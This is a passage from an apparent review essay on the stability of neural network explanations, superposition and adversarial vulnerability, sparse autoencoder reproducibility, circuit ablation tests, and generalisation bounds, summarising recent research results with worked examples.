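Mehrpanah, Gamba and Azizpour (2026), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization*, trained networks on ImageNette in several ways. For each picture, they then searched for the small change that turned the gradient map furthest, while penalising any change in the output. Their sensitivity score is 0 if the map keeps its direction and can approach 2 if it reverses. A score of 0.61 means that the map has turned by at least 36 degrees, and 0.10 by at least 6.

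| Training | ResNet-50 accuracy | ResNet-50 sensitivity | ViT-B/16 accuracy | ViT-B/16 sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 77% | 0.61 | 67% | 0.11 |
| Adversarial | 78% | 0.21 | 68% | 0.08 |
| Penalty on the input gradient | 84% | 0.11 | 74% | 0.08 |
| Large learning rate | 83% | 0.10 | 73% | 0.07 |
| Softplus from the start | 75% | 0.10 | 63% | 0.07 |
| Softplus swapped in afterwards | 10% | 0.00 | 59% | 0.06 |

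Adversarial training cut the sensitivity of the ResNet-50 maps by about two thirds, so making predictions robust does help the explanations. But it helped less than the gradient penalty, which made training take about four times as long, or a large learning rate, which added no training time. Mehrpanah and colleagues attribute the learning rate's effect to large steps tending to end in flatter regions, and they offer a proof of this tendency under simplifying assumptions. The transformer, ViT-B/16, had much less room to improve. Stability scores can mislead, since the ResNet-50 in the last row had perfectly stable maps but had been reduced to guessing among ten classes.

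The gains also depend on the explanation method, even within a single network. Some explanations of transformers display the attention weights between patches. Training that stabilized gradient maps often failed to stabilize these attention maps, and sometimes made them less stable. Mehrpanah and colleagues trace the problem to softmax, which makes the attention weights sum to 1. A large learning rate concentrates the weights on fewer patches, and a small change to the picture can then shift them more. When the researchers replaced softmax with another function, the large learning rate stabilized the attention maps as well.

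Bhusal and colleagues found that their adversarially trained networks had sparser gradient maps, which changed less when they added noise to the picture. But the maps did worse on relative output stability, which compares how much a map changes with how much the output scores change. On Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small pictures of clothing, this measure rose from 11.0 to 13.1, where lower is better. They interpreted the rise as a hidden drawback of adversarial training. The measure itself may explain part of the rise, because adversarial training also makes the output scores change less. For example, if noise changes a map by 10 units and the output scores by 5 before adversarial training, the ratio is 2. If it changes them by 6 and 2 afterward, the ratio is 3, even though the map is steadier.

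Slightly blurring the network's internal feature maps during adversarial training reduced the problem. The score on Fashion-MNIST fell to 11.8, and the network remained about as accurate and robust as before.

There is less evidence on whether robust training makes explanations more consistent across random seeds. *A Human-Centric Approach to Explainable AI for Personalized Education* (2025) describes adversarial training of networks on data from individual university-level courses. The robust networks were about as accurate as the ordinary ones, and their explanations included fewer features and varied less between seeds. This effect was clear in only some courses, and the robust networks tended to overfit when training examples were few. Adversarial training discourages reliance on fragile features, so it may reduce the number of equally good solutions that different seeds can lead to,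 but nobody has shown that this explains the result.

### Whether the maps only look better

Robust training may make gradient maps look better without making them more informative. Etmann and colleagues' alignment is highest when the map is a copy of the photograph, which would not show which parts of the photograph mattered. People also respond to appearance. Bhusal and colleagues showed gradient maps to 65 graduate students with experience in computer vision and asked them to rate, from 1 to 5, how much they agreed that they trusted the classification, given the map. Ratings averaged 2.02 for ordinary networks and 3.08 for adversarially trained ones, even though the adversarially trained networks were about ten percentage points less accurate on unaltered pictures. The students never had to use a map to predict what a network would do, so their ratings are weak evidence that the maps were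 informative.

Ilyas and colleagues argue that smoothing a heat map after training hides features that the network still uses, whereas robust training penalizes the network for using them. The gradient of a robust network is still the exact gradient of the deployed model, so if it looks clearer, the function itself has become simpler or now depends on features that people can see.

Tests of faithfulness weakly support the reply. Bhusal and colleagues removed the pixels that each map ranked highest and measured how far accuracy dropped, counting a larger drop as more faithful. On CIFAR-10, adversarial training raised the score from 0.20 to 0.23 for gradient maps and from 0.42 to 0.49 for integrated gradients. On Fashion-MNIST, both scores fell by 0.01. These scores come from different networks, and a network may be more sensitive to missing pixels for reasons unrelated to its explanations.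 Still, they give no sign that the clearer maps were less faithful.

*Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions* (2025) points out that adversarial training favours features that match human perception in images but need not do so in other kinds of data, where the training can make explanations less faithful. Even for images, the match is uneven. Paiton and colleagues found that after adversarial training, the classes just across the decision boundary from an image were more varied and less related to it in meaning.

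Kiourti and colleagues recommend judging explanation methods separately from models. By that standard, these experiments improve the models but leave most of the explanation methods unchanged. They do not help an auditor who has to explain an ordinary network already in use.

Robust features can also be the wrong ones. The metal token in the hospital X-rays is large and bright, so tiny changes to the pixels would not remove it, and adversarial training would not train a network to ignore it. The network's predictions and heat maps could both be stable even if it used the token to diagnose pneumonia, though a faithful map would at least show the token clearly. *Explanation-Guided Adversarial Training for Robust and Interpretable Models* (2026) notes that stable explanations do not guarantee that a model uses the right features, and adds an objective for the explanations to adversarial training.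 Someone still has to decide which features are right, and that takes knowledge of pneumonia more than a theory of neural networks.

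## Experiments on the features inside networks

Adversarial training changes which patterns a network relies on, but experiments on it mostly don't show how the network stores those patterns. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability have proposed that one property of this storage, called superposition, makes networks both hard to interpret and easy to fool. If they are right, reducing superposition would make models more robust and easier to explain, and a theory of superposition would be a good example of the kind people hope will lead to robust models.

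### Interference between overlapping features

The outputs of one layer of a network form a list of numbers, the activations. Many researchers think that each property a network has learned to detect, such as "is written in French", corresponds to a direction in the space of these lists. They call such a property a feature too, although it belongs to the whole input and not to one pixel. If feature i is present with strength a_i and has direction v_i, of length 1, the activations are

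h = a_1v_1 + a_2v_2 + … + a_Mv_M

A later layer can read the strength of feature j by projecting h onto v_j:

v_j · h = a_j + Σ_{i≠j} a_i (v_i · v_j)

The sum on the right is interference from the other features. It is zero if all the directions are at right angles, but a layer with n units has room for only n such directions. A network can store more features than that by letting their directions overlap slightly, which is called superposition. This works because most features are absent from most inputs, so few terms in the sum are nonzero for any given input.

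Suppose one feature overlaps 50 others by 0.1 each. On an ordinary input, perhaps two of the 50 are present at strength 0.5, and together they shift the first feature's reading by 0.1. The network can remove this error by ignoring readings below 0.2. But an attacker who nudges all 50 up by 0.05 shifts the reading by 50 × 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.25, which is above the threshold. Nudges of the same size in random directions would mostly cancel, typically shifting the reading by only about 0.035. Interference can therefore be harmless in ordinary use, and even under random noise, but still help an attacker.

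Superposition also makes single units hard to interpret, because each unit takes part in many features. But a unit can respond to several unrelated properties without superposition, as Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in their survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*. For example, if two units store one feature along (1, 1) and another along (1, −1), each unit responds to both features, but the directions are at right angles and don't interfere. Units that are hard to interpret are therefore weak evidence of superposition.

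### Toy models with known features

Nobody has a full list of the features in a real network, so nobody can count how many of them overlap. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, began with a toy model that Elhage and colleagues had introduced in 2022. Its input is a list of 100 features, which the network squeezes into 20 units and then tries to restore:

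h = Wx, x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Training minimises the squared difference between x and x′. If every feature is present in every input, overlap between features adds a lot of error, and the network has no superposition. If features are rare, the network stores many more of them than it has units.

Gorton and Lewis varied the amount of superposition in 30 networks to see how it affected robustness. They did this by training the networks on data in which the chance that a feature was present ranged from 100% down to 10%. They then altered the inputs by up to 10% of the average input's length, in a direction that raised the error. Networks with more superposition were more vulnerable. With a different attack, calculated from the weights, the correlation between superposition and vulnerability was about 0.99. In one clear exception, vulnerability dipped when the networks stored features in pairs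 pointing in opposite directions, perhaps because the interference within a pair is then negative and ReLU removes it. Changing how rare the features are also changes the test data, but Gorton and Lewis argue that this should have made the effect look smaller than it is.

They also tried the reverse, changing robustness and measuring superposition. Networks trained on an even mix of clean and attacked inputs stored fewer features per unit. In the pair they examined closely, the ordinary network had about twice as much average interference as the robust one. The robust networks were often more robust than their level of superposition would predict, so which features overlap seems to matter as well as how many do.

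In *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, Elimadi (2026) used the same toy model to find out which features adversarial training removes. The data contained 30 strong features, multiplied by 6.0, and 70 weak ones, multiplied by 0.2. The weak ones represented the non-robust features that Ilyas and colleagues had described. At all four levels of rarity tested, the adversarially trained network dropped exactly the 70 weak features. At two of the levels, the ordinary network dropped none.

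The data almost guarantee the perfect match, so it is less impressive than it sounds. The attacker may change an input by a tenth of the average input's length, which for these data is roughly 1. A weak feature is never larger than 0.2, so erasing or faking one takes only a fraction of that change. Dropping a weak feature adds at most 0.04 to the network's squared error, whereas dropping a strong one can add up to 36. The experiment shows that adversarial training discards signals much smaller than the attack, which leaves less to store, but it doesn't show that the fragile patterns in real photographs are weak in the same sense.

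### How a crowded layer picks the wrong class

In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026) studied classification, where the effect of an attack is easier to follow. In their synthetic task, each input contains evidence for several classes, and the right answer is the class with the most evidence. The network has to pass this evidence through a layer with fewer units than there are classes.

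The problem appears even in a layer with two units and four classes. Suppose classes 1 and 3 point in opposite directions along the first unit, and classes 2 and 4 along the second. If xᵢ is the evidence for class i, the score for class 1 is x₁ − x₃ and the score for class 2 is x₂ − x₄. With evidence (0.6, 0.5, 0, 0), the scores are 0.6 and 0.5, and the network correctly picks class 1. If an attacker raises x₃ from 0 to 0.15, the score for class 1 falls to 0.45 and the network picks class 2. Class 1 is still the right answer, and the attacker did not change the evidence for class 1 or class 2.

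Stevinson and colleagues derived the most efficient change of this kind. If W_e is the matrix that maps the input to the crowded layer, and w_j and w_k are the directions of the present class and the attacker's target, the best small change δ is proportional to

W_eᵀ(w_k − w_j)

They then ran the usual gradient search for adversarial examples without giving it this formula. The changes it found closely matched the formula, with a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97. When they gave the layer as many units as there were classes, the network learned directions at right angles to each other, and none of 1,000 attacks succeeded. This is a clean demonstration that superposition is enough to make a network vulnerable.

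The same experiments suggest why an attack on one network often fools another. When the evidence for different classes varied independently, networks trained from different random seeds arranged their directions differently, and only 5% of attacks transferred between them. When certain classes regularly occurred together, the data led every network to nearly the same arrangement, and 98% of attacks transferred.

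Stevinson and colleagues' account partly competes with that of Ilyas and colleagues, who attribute the weakness to fragile patterns in the data. Stevinson and colleagues argue that a pattern's fragility depends on how the network stores it. The same pattern could be robust in one network and fragile in another, depending on whether it is stored at right angles to the directions that decide the class. Ilyas and colleagues' explanation suggests making the network ignore the pattern, while Stevinson and colleagues' suggests making the network store it differently. Stevinson and colleagues present their explanation as an addition to existing ones, because attackers exploit whichever weakness requires the smallest change to the input.

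### Indirect evidence from real networks

To look for superposition in real networks, researchers mostly rely on sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a small extra network that someone trains on the activations h of one layer. It turns h into a much longer list z, in which most entries are zero, and then tries to rebuild h from it:

z = ReLU(W_enc h + b), ĥ = W_dec z

Training minimises ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σ|z_i|. The first term penalises reconstruction error, and the second pushes most entries of z towards zero. A common variant, TopK, drops the second term and keeps only the k largest entries. Each entry, called a latent, has its own direction in activation space, which researchers treat as a candidate feature of the network. They label each latent by looking at the inputs that activate it most.

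Gorton and Lewis trained such autoencoders on several versions of ResNet18, an image classifier, which other researchers had adversarially trained on ImageNet against attacks of different sizes. With the same number of active latents, the autoencoders rebuilt the activations of the more robust versions more accurately. Gorton and Lewis take this to mean that the robust versions have less superposition, since overlapping features are harder to untangle. They say they can't think of another change in the network that would have this effect, but storing fewer features could. A layer of 20 units would probably be easier to rebuild if it stored 10 features than if it stored 20, though neither case needs any superposition. The experiment also tests only how robustness affects superposition, not the reverse, because nobody has a way to change the amount of superposition in a real network and hold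 everything else fixed.

They also found that attacked images activated more latents than ordinary ones. In the last stage of the network, a strong attack raised the average from 126 to 351, as one would expect if it worked by activating many features at once. A weaker, one-step attack raised it only to 128. The increase may also occur simply because attacked images produce activations unfamiliar to an autoencoder trained on ordinary images. *Feature Purification* (2020) had reported a related pattern, in which the changes that fool ordinary networks are dense mixtures of features, while those that fool robust networks are purer and look more like real images.

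The strongest evidence against a simple link comes from Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*. They count a layer's features by how evenly the autoencoder's latents share the total activation. If p_i is the share of latent i, the effective number of features is

F = e^H, where H = −Σ p_i ln p_i

Four latents with equal shares give F = 4. If one latent has 97% of the total and the other three have 1% each, F is about 1.2. Dividing F by the number of units gives a measure of superposition.

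Bereska and colleagues found that adversarial training could raise or lower this measure, depending on the task and the network. If superposition caused vulnerability, the measure should always fall. With two classes, the number of effective features up to doubled, and with ten it fell by up to 60%. Wider networks tended to gain features and narrow ones to lose them. In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, the early layers lost up to half of their features, while the deep layers had up to four times more. ImageNet is a much harder task than CIFAR-10, so this pattern may be compatible with Gorton and Lewis's result. But it isn't compatible with the idea that networks become robust only by reducing superposition.

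Stevinson and colleagues tested their account on vision transformers with a narrow layer inserted just before the class scores. From the overlap between class directions, they predicted how an attack that turns a truck into a car, for example, would also change the scores for horses and ships. On CIFAR-10, the correlation between predicted and actual changes was 0.89 when the layer had two units and 0.16 when it had ten. So interference shapes attacks on real images when the layer is crowded. But Shi and colleagues note that the transformers' resistance to attack stayed low and roughly flat as the crowding eased. The class scores were therefore not the main source of the weakness, though the earlier layers may still have had plenty of superposition.

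Shi and colleagues conclude that controlled examples link overlapping directions to vulnerability, but that nobody yet knows how common or necessary this mechanism is in deep networks. That seems right, since superposition is a cause of vulnerability in toy models, but the evidence from real networks is correlational and relies on proxies that don't always agree.

The case for superposition as a common cause is even weaker for fragile heat maps. In the example with four classes and two units, the network is easy to fool, but the gradient of the score for class 1 is (1, 0, −1, 0) at every input, so the gradient map doesn't change as long as the predicted class stays the same. The function max(x₁, x₂) doesn't need to store overlapping features, yet its gradient jumps while its output stays steady. Superposition may help explain why networks are hard to read and why attacks on them succeed,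 but sharp bends can make explanations fragile without it.

### Do internal explanations hold up better?

Unlike a gradient heat map, a sparse autoencoder has to be trained before it can explain a network, which adds another random seed. One might still hope that its explanations would be more stable, since they are built from the network's own features, while a heat map describes the network from the outside.

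Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, measured how much the random seed affects the features an autoencoder learns. They trained pairs of autoencoders on the same layer of the same language model, with the same data in the same order, and changed only the starting weights. They counted a latent as shared if the other autoencoder had a counterpart whose encoder and decoder directions both had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with its own. For autoencoders with about 131,000 latents on Llama 3 8B, only 30% of latents were shared. For smaller autoencoders on the much smaller Pythia 160M, 42% were shared, and about 35% of the latents in a typical autoencoder had no counterpart in any of eight others.

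The language model was identical throughout, so these differences come from the explanation method, and a better understanding of how the language model was trained would not remove them. Some of the unmatched latents had clear meanings, so a researcher who trains a single autoencoder will probably miss features that another seed would have found. The share of matching latents depends a good deal on the design. It was lower for larger autoencoders and rose with longer training. Earlier studies of smaller autoencoders without TopK had found that over 90% of latents were shared.

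Later work makes the disagreement look less serious. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2, an older language model. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other runs, but most features reappeared in either nearly all of them or almost none. The unstable features were active less often and tended to respond to surface details such as fragments of words. Removing them also did less damage than removing stable features, even when the researchers removed four times as many.

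The unstable features from different runs also covered much the same region of activation space. This can happen because the same point can be described using different axes. In two dimensions, for example, the point (1, 1) is two features, each at strength 1, if the axes run along the sides of the page, but one feature at strength 1.41 if an axis runs along the diagonal. Both descriptions are exact, and the data may give no reason to prefer either. The region is fairly large, though, with an effective dimension of about 60% of the layer's, so knowing that a feature lies inside it is not very informative. Gerasimov and colleagues also built a new autoencoder from the features that recurred most often, and after brief tuning it rebuilt the activations about as well as an ordinary one.

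An autoencoder can also consistently learn the wrong features. Suppose a language model has one feature for "begins with S" and another for the word "short". An autoencoder that copied these features would need two active latents whenever the word appeared, each at strength 1, for a penalty of 2. If its latent for "short" also includes the direction for "begins with S", it needs only that latent, and the penalty falls to 1 with equally accurate reconstruction. Training therefore favours a latent for "begins with S" that does not activate on "short". Shi and colleagues describe this case in an autoencoder for the language model Gemma 2 2B. They also report that autoencoders whose directions barely moved from their random starting values scored nearly as well as fully trained ones on several common evaluations. This result parallels the tests that randomised a network's weights to check its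 heat maps.

Internal explanations are also often not robust to small changes in the input. In *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders*, Li, Srinivas and colleagues (2025) compared the most active latents before and after changing a single word or word fragment in a short text. When a word was replaced with a synonym, 66% to 73% of these latents remained among the most active across three language models. When the replacement was chosen to disrupt them as much as possible, only about 20% to 30% did.

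To check whether the model's representation of the text had changed, Li and colleagues trained simple classifiers on its activations to detect a broad property, such as whether a review was positive. The damaging replacements raised the share of texts in which these classifiers missed the property by at most 4.5 percentage points. The broad meaning thus survived in the activations while most of the listed concepts changed. But a classifier for one broad property would not detect finer changes, and in a ten-word text, a synonym can alter a tenth of the content. The most important concepts were also more stable than the overall list. Replacing a word with a synonym never switched off any of the strongest latents the researchers tracked.

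None of these studies compares autoencoders with heat maps on the same model. Comparing these overlap figures for concepts with those for pixels would also be misleading, because a pixel can lose its rank to a neighbour. Still, the results show that working with internal features doesn't remove the problem. Stevinson and colleagues, however, found that transformers trained from different seeds had very similar patterns of overlap between classes, with correlations of 0.80 to 0.99. Some internal structure therefore survives retraining, at least when the labels determine in advance which directions to compare.

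### Several circuits for one behaviour

A full internal explanation includes both the features and a circuit, which specifies the components that use those features and how they do so. Researchers often test a proposed circuit by removing the rest of the network, an operation called ablation, and checking whether the behaviour it is meant to explain remains.

More than one circuit can pass the same test. Suppose a model closes a bracket if either component A or component B detects an open one, and both do on a given text. A circuit with only A or only B would pass. Two researchers could therefore publish different explanations of the same output, each supported by a successful experiment. The full explanation is that either component is enough, so the disagreement in this case comes from looking for the smallest circuit that works.

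The test can also miss components that matter. If component A adds 5 to a score and component B subtracts 5, removing both leaves the score unchanged, so neither appears to be involved. Removing only one would change the score by 5.

Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, built a stricter test into the way they construct explanations. They split a model's weights instead of its activations. Each weight matrix W becomes a sum of very simple matrices,

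W ≈ u_1v_1ᵀ + u_2v_2ᵀ + … + u_Cv_Cᵀ

together with a small remainder, so that the pieces add up to the real weights. For every position in a text, a second network estimates how important each piece is there, with a number g between 0 and 1. An adversary may then multiply each piece by any number between g and 1. A piece with g = 1 has to stay as it is, and a piece with g = 0 can be removed wholly, partly or not at all. Training searches for the combination of removals that changes the model's output most, and adjusts the pieces and the estimates to make that change small. It also pushes towards using as few pieces as possible.

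The requirement rules out a kind of fake explanation that works like a lookup table, with a separate piece for every training text that produces the right output on that text alone. Such an explanation would pass a test that removed all the unused pieces together, but it would fail as soon as the adversary left some of them in. The requirement also exposes the pair of components that cancel, since removing only one of them changes the output. It does not settle whether A or B is the important one in the bracket example, because the model works with either one marked as important, whatever the adversary does to the other. Real models may well contain such cases. In the model they studied, Bushnaq and colleagues found two interactions between pieces with mostly overlapping roles, one of which detects "it" followed by a verb such as "is".

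That model was a small language model with 67 million parameters. The method left about 10,000 pieces in use, of which an average of 205 mattered at any one position. People could describe the roles of many of the pieces, and the researchers could edit one by hand to change how the model predicted emoticons. When the model ran with only the pieces marked as important, its average loss rose from 2.71 to at least 2.94, so the typical probability it gave to the correct next word fragment fell by about a fifth. By this measure, the reduced model was no better than the original had been after about 12% of its training.

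The resistance to adversarial removal was limited. Bushnaq and colleagues measured how far the output moved with the KL divergence, which is 0 when two sets of predictions are identical. It depended heavily on how long the adversary searched:

| Steps of search | KL divergence from the original output |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.3 |
| 320 | 40.2 |

So removing some combinations of supposedly unimportant pieces wrecks the model's output. Bushnaq and colleagues think that a better search during training could improve these figures substantially, but they doubt that complete resistance is desirable, because of interference. Fifty unused pieces that each shift a result by 0.005 are negligible in ordinary use, but an adversary who makes them all push in the same direction can shift it by 0.25. To withstand that adversary, an explanation must list all fifty,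 which would make it more robust but might make it too long to explain much to a person.

Too little resistance is also a problem, because researchers can't combine explanations of single texts into an account of the whole model if those explanations break down whenever someone leaves in a few extra pieces. Bushnaq and colleagues have no firm rule for how much resistance to require. They suggest asking which removals people will realistically make when they study or edit a model, and on which inputs, and requiring the explanation to hold under those conditions.

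## What theories of generalisation explain

Researchers who analyse a network's internals have to decide what counts as a feature and how robust an explanation must be, because no theory of learning settles either point. Most learning theory instead tries to explain why a network that fits its training data also does well on new data. Watson and colleagues blamed the fragility of explanations partly on ignorance about this. It therefore matters how much of this is now understood, and whether that understanding bears on explanations at all.

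### Bounds that cover every model

A generalisation bound is a guarantee that a model's error on new data exceeds its error on the training data by no more than a stated amount. It holds with a chosen probability, such as 95%, provided that the training examples and the new ones are independent draws from the same source. The classical way to prove one is uniform convergence, which means showing that the two errors are close for every model in a class at once. They must then be close for whichever model training picks. For a class of N models and n training examples, the simplest version is

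true error ≤ training error + √((ln N + ln(1/δ)) / 2n)

where 1 − δ is the probability that the guarantee holds. A larger class gives a weaker guarantee. For infinite classes, a measure of capacity takes the place of ln N. Capacity is roughly the ability of a class to fit arbitrary labels, and counting parameters is a poor way to estimate it. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, give the example of the curves sin(αx). They have a single parameter but infinite capacity, because a curve that oscillates fast enough can give any labels to as many suitably placed points as one likes.

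Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) tested this ability in real networks in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*. They gave each of the 50,000 training images in CIFAR-10 a random label and trained ordinary image networks on them. A network with 1.6 million weights learned every random label and did no better than guessing on the test images. With the true labels, the same network also fitted the training set perfectly, but got 86% of the test images right. Adding two common measures against overfitting raised that only to 89%, so they were not the main reason it generalised.

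If a class of models can fit any labels, it includes models that classify every training image correctly but get nearly all other images wrong. A guarantee for the whole class must also hold for those models, so it cannot show that the good ones will work on new images.

One might hope to repair the method by counting only the models that training actually reaches. Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, showed that this can fail too. They trained five-layer networks on handwritten digits, updating the weights after every example, and computed two published bounds that depend on the sizes of the learned weights. As the number m of training examples grew, test error fell like 1/m^0.43, but the bounds grew at least as fast as m^0.68. Ten times as much data would cut the error by about 63% and make the bounds nearly five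 times weaker. (The bounds behaved better when each update used more examples.)

Nagarajan and Kolter also constructed cases, including a linear classifier trained by gradient descent, where uniform convergence provably fails. Even when the analysis covers only models that training produces and whose test error is below some small ε, the best guarantee still allows a gap of nearly 1 between training and test error. The decision boundaries of these models are simple overall but have "microscopic complexities". Random test inputs rarely land where these matter, but an attacker might look for them.

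### Bounds that charge for one model

PAC-Bayes bounds avoid the problem by charging for the model that training found instead of for the whole class. (The name joins "probably approximately correct" to the Bayesian idea of a prior.) Before seeing the data, one gives every possible model h a share P(h) of a total of 1. Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, states the simplest relative of these bounds:

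true error ≤ training error + √((ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ)) / 2n)

The term ln(1/P(h)) measures the complexity of a model h in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits). If P assigns more probability to models that can be stored in shorter files, the term roughly equals the length of the file needed to rebuild h. The full PAC-Bayes version saves some bits by describing a distribution of good models instead of specifying one exactly.

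Suppose a network trained on 50,000 images has a complexity term of 5,000 nats, so it fits in a file of about 900 bytes. At 95% confidence, ln(1/δ) is 3.0, so the allowed gap is √(5,003 / 100,000) ≈ 0.22. If the network makes no errors on the training images, its error rate on new ones is at most 22%. A million weights stored at 32 bits each would give a gap of 15, which is useless because an error rate can't exceed 1. The bound is informative here only if the file is smaller than about 18 kilobytes.

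The same arithmetic gives different bounds for real and random labels. There are 10^50,000 ways to give 50,000 images one of ten labels each. A network that has memorised a typical random labelling therefore needs a description of about 50,000 × ln 10 ≈ 115,000 nats, which puts the bound on the gap between training and test error above 1. A network trained on the true labels can have a far shorter description, because true labels follow patterns. Uniform convergence can't distinguish the two cases, because the class of models is the same in both.

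An ordinary test shows how good a particular network is much better than a bound computed from training data does. With 10,000 held-out images, the complexity term disappears because nobody used those images to choose the network, and the gap is √(3.0 / 20,000) ≈ 0.012. The main reason to compute a bound from training data is to learn why networks generalise.

These bounds have become much tighter. *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds at the ImageNet Scale* (2018) presented the first such bound for networks of practical size. It limited the error of an ImageNet classifier to at most 96.5%, compared with 99.9% for guessing among the 1,000 classes. In *PAC-Bayes Compression Bounds So Tight That They Can Explain Generalization*, Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2022) restricted training to a small random subspace of the weights and rounded the coordinates, so that the trained network could be stored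 in very little space. Their bound on CIFAR-10 error was 58.2%, compared with 90% for the best earlier bound of this kind.

Wilson, who worked on that paper, later cited a much better figure from it, 16.6%, but the researchers got that figure by first training the prior on part of the data. As Lotfi and colleagues point out, the prior alone then does about as well as the bound, and checking the prior on the remaining data is essentially an ordinary test. The 58.2% figure is therefore the better measure of how much the theory explains.

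For language models with billions of parameters, the tightest generalisation bounds come from Qiu, Finzi and colleagues (2026), in *Requential Coding*. Their method describes a model by how it learned, without storing its weights. A teacher network trains on real text. A student network generates candidate passages, a selection rule picks one so that the chosen passages follow the teacher's distribution, and the student trains on it. Rebuilding the student requires only a list of which candidates the rule picked, and the list is short when the two networks' predictions are already similar. For models trained on 20 tokens (words or word fragments) per weight, a common ratio, the list takes about 1 bit per weight. Larger models needed even fewer bits per weight, so the guaranteed generalisation gap shrank with scale. They also needed fewer bits in total than small models to reach the same loss.

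This code describes the student, not the network trained on real text. Many earlier bounds likewise hold only for a compressed or randomised version of a network. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks without any modification* (2025) aims to remove this restriction. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) extends the approach to language models given further training on tasks with checkable answers, by compressing only the change in the weights.

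### Why training finds simple functions

The bounds are tighter for models with short descriptions, but they don't explain why training finds such models. A network with more weights than examples can usually fit the data in infinitely many ways, and the tendency of training to end at one kind of solution is called implicit bias. This bias is well understood for linear models, where gradient descent starting from zero finds the solution whose weights have the smallest squared length. In the earlier example with two equal features, training from zero therefore gave (0.5, 0.5), which has a squared length of 0.5. The weights (1, 0) and (101, −100) fit just as well, but their squared lengths are 1 and 20,201.

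Engineers can also build a preference for simple solutions into a model. Wilson takes a 150th-degree polynomial and adds a penalty γʲw_j² for the coefficient w_j of each power xʲ. Both y = x and y = x¹⁰ pass through the points (0, 0) and (1, 1), but with γ = 2 the penalty is 2 for the first and 1,024 for the second. The polynomial fits simple data with a simple curve, but it can still fit pure noise. Wilson calls this a soft inductive bias, because it favours some solutions without ruling any out.

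This polynomial reproduces benign overfitting, in which a model fits noisy training data perfectly and still predicts well. Sterkenburg and colleagues show why the classical theory can't account for it. Suppose 10% of labels, chosen at random, are wrong in both the training data and new data. A model that fits every training label then has a training error of 0 and a true error of at least 10%. Any bound on the gap between these errors must therefore be at least 10%, however much data there is, even if the model is nearly as accurate as possible.

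Wilson concludes that deep learning needs no new theory of generalisation, since much simpler models behave the same way and decades-old bounds describe the behaviour. His case is good for the phenomena he picks, such as double descent. In double descent, test error falls as models grow, rises around the size at which they can just fit the training data, and then falls again. *Applying statistical learning theory to deep learning* (2023) estimates that researchers understand about 95% of this phenomenon. But the same lectures say that, outside least-squares problems, researchers don't yet know when overfitting is harmful and when it is benign. *Deep learning* (2021), a review of the statistical theory, also covers no results that show a benefit from making networks deeper.

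Sterkenburg and colleagues object to the word "simple". Classical theory has a theorem linking the capacity of a model class to generalisation, but they know of no such theorem for the simplicity of a single model. That simplicity also depends on the language used to describe the model. Wilson's bound applies to single models, but it doesn't link simplicity to generalisation, because it holds for any prior, including one that gives the most probability to functions people would call complicated. A model gets a good guarantee if it fits the data and the prior gave it high probability. The theorem doesn't explain why such models so often fit real data.

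Researchers also disagree about what produces the bias. Wilson argues that solutions that generalise well take up most of the space of well-fitting weights, so almost any search would find one. In *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?*, Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues (2025) studied this idea in matrix factorisation, a simplified stand-in for a network, by comparing gradient descent with drawing random weights until some fit. They proved that randomly drawn solutions generalise worse as the model gets wider, until they do no better than chance. In the linear case, these solutions generalise better as the model gets deeper, until they do so perfectly. In their experiments, gradient descent generalised well throughout.

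### A mechanics of learning

Simon and colleagues also think that networks favour simple functions, but they want to know how training brings this about. They expect a theory that they call learning mechanics, and give five lines of evidence that it is coming:

1. Some simplified networks are exactly solvable. In deep networks without nonlinear steps, for example, training picks up the strongest patterns in the data first.
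2. Infinitely large networks are often easier to analyse than finite ones. As width goes to infinity, the scale of the output determines whether a network's internal features change during training or stay almost frozen.
3. Some overall measurements follow simple laws. Test loss, for instance, falls as a power of model size, data and computation.
4. Researchers can calculate how settings such as the learning rate should change with a network's width, so they can tune a small network and reuse the settings on a large one.
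5. Networks with different designs, data or tasks often develop similar internal representations, and the similarity grows with size and performance.

One of the laws is a good example of the theory working. If every update uses all the training data, the sharpest curvature of the loss tends to rise until it reaches 2/η, where η is the learning rate, and then hovers there. The value 2/η can be derived from the simple loss ½λw², where λ is the curvature and each step multiplies w by 1 − ηλ. With η = 0.01, the border between shrinking and growing swings in w is at λ = 2/η = 200. A curvature of 150 gives a factor of −0.5, so w shrinks, while a curvature of 250 gives −1.5, so w swings ever more widely.

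This curvature describes how the loss responds to changes in the weights, whereas heat maps change abruptly because of how the output responds to changes in the input. The two may be connected, since Mehrpanah and colleagues found that a large learning rate made gradient maps steadier. Simon and colleagues list as an open problem how the loss's curvature affects the features a network learns.

Learning mechanics aims to predict averages over many weights and examples, whereas classical theory sought worst-case guarantees. Simon and colleagues accept that it will leave things out, because a theory that included every detail would be as complex as what it describes. But the reasons for a single decision are the kind of detail it would omit.

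They also hold that the central obstacle is complexity rather than opacity, meaning only that nothing about training is hidden. This is consistent with Stein and Raidl's view that networks are opaque even when all the numbers are visible.

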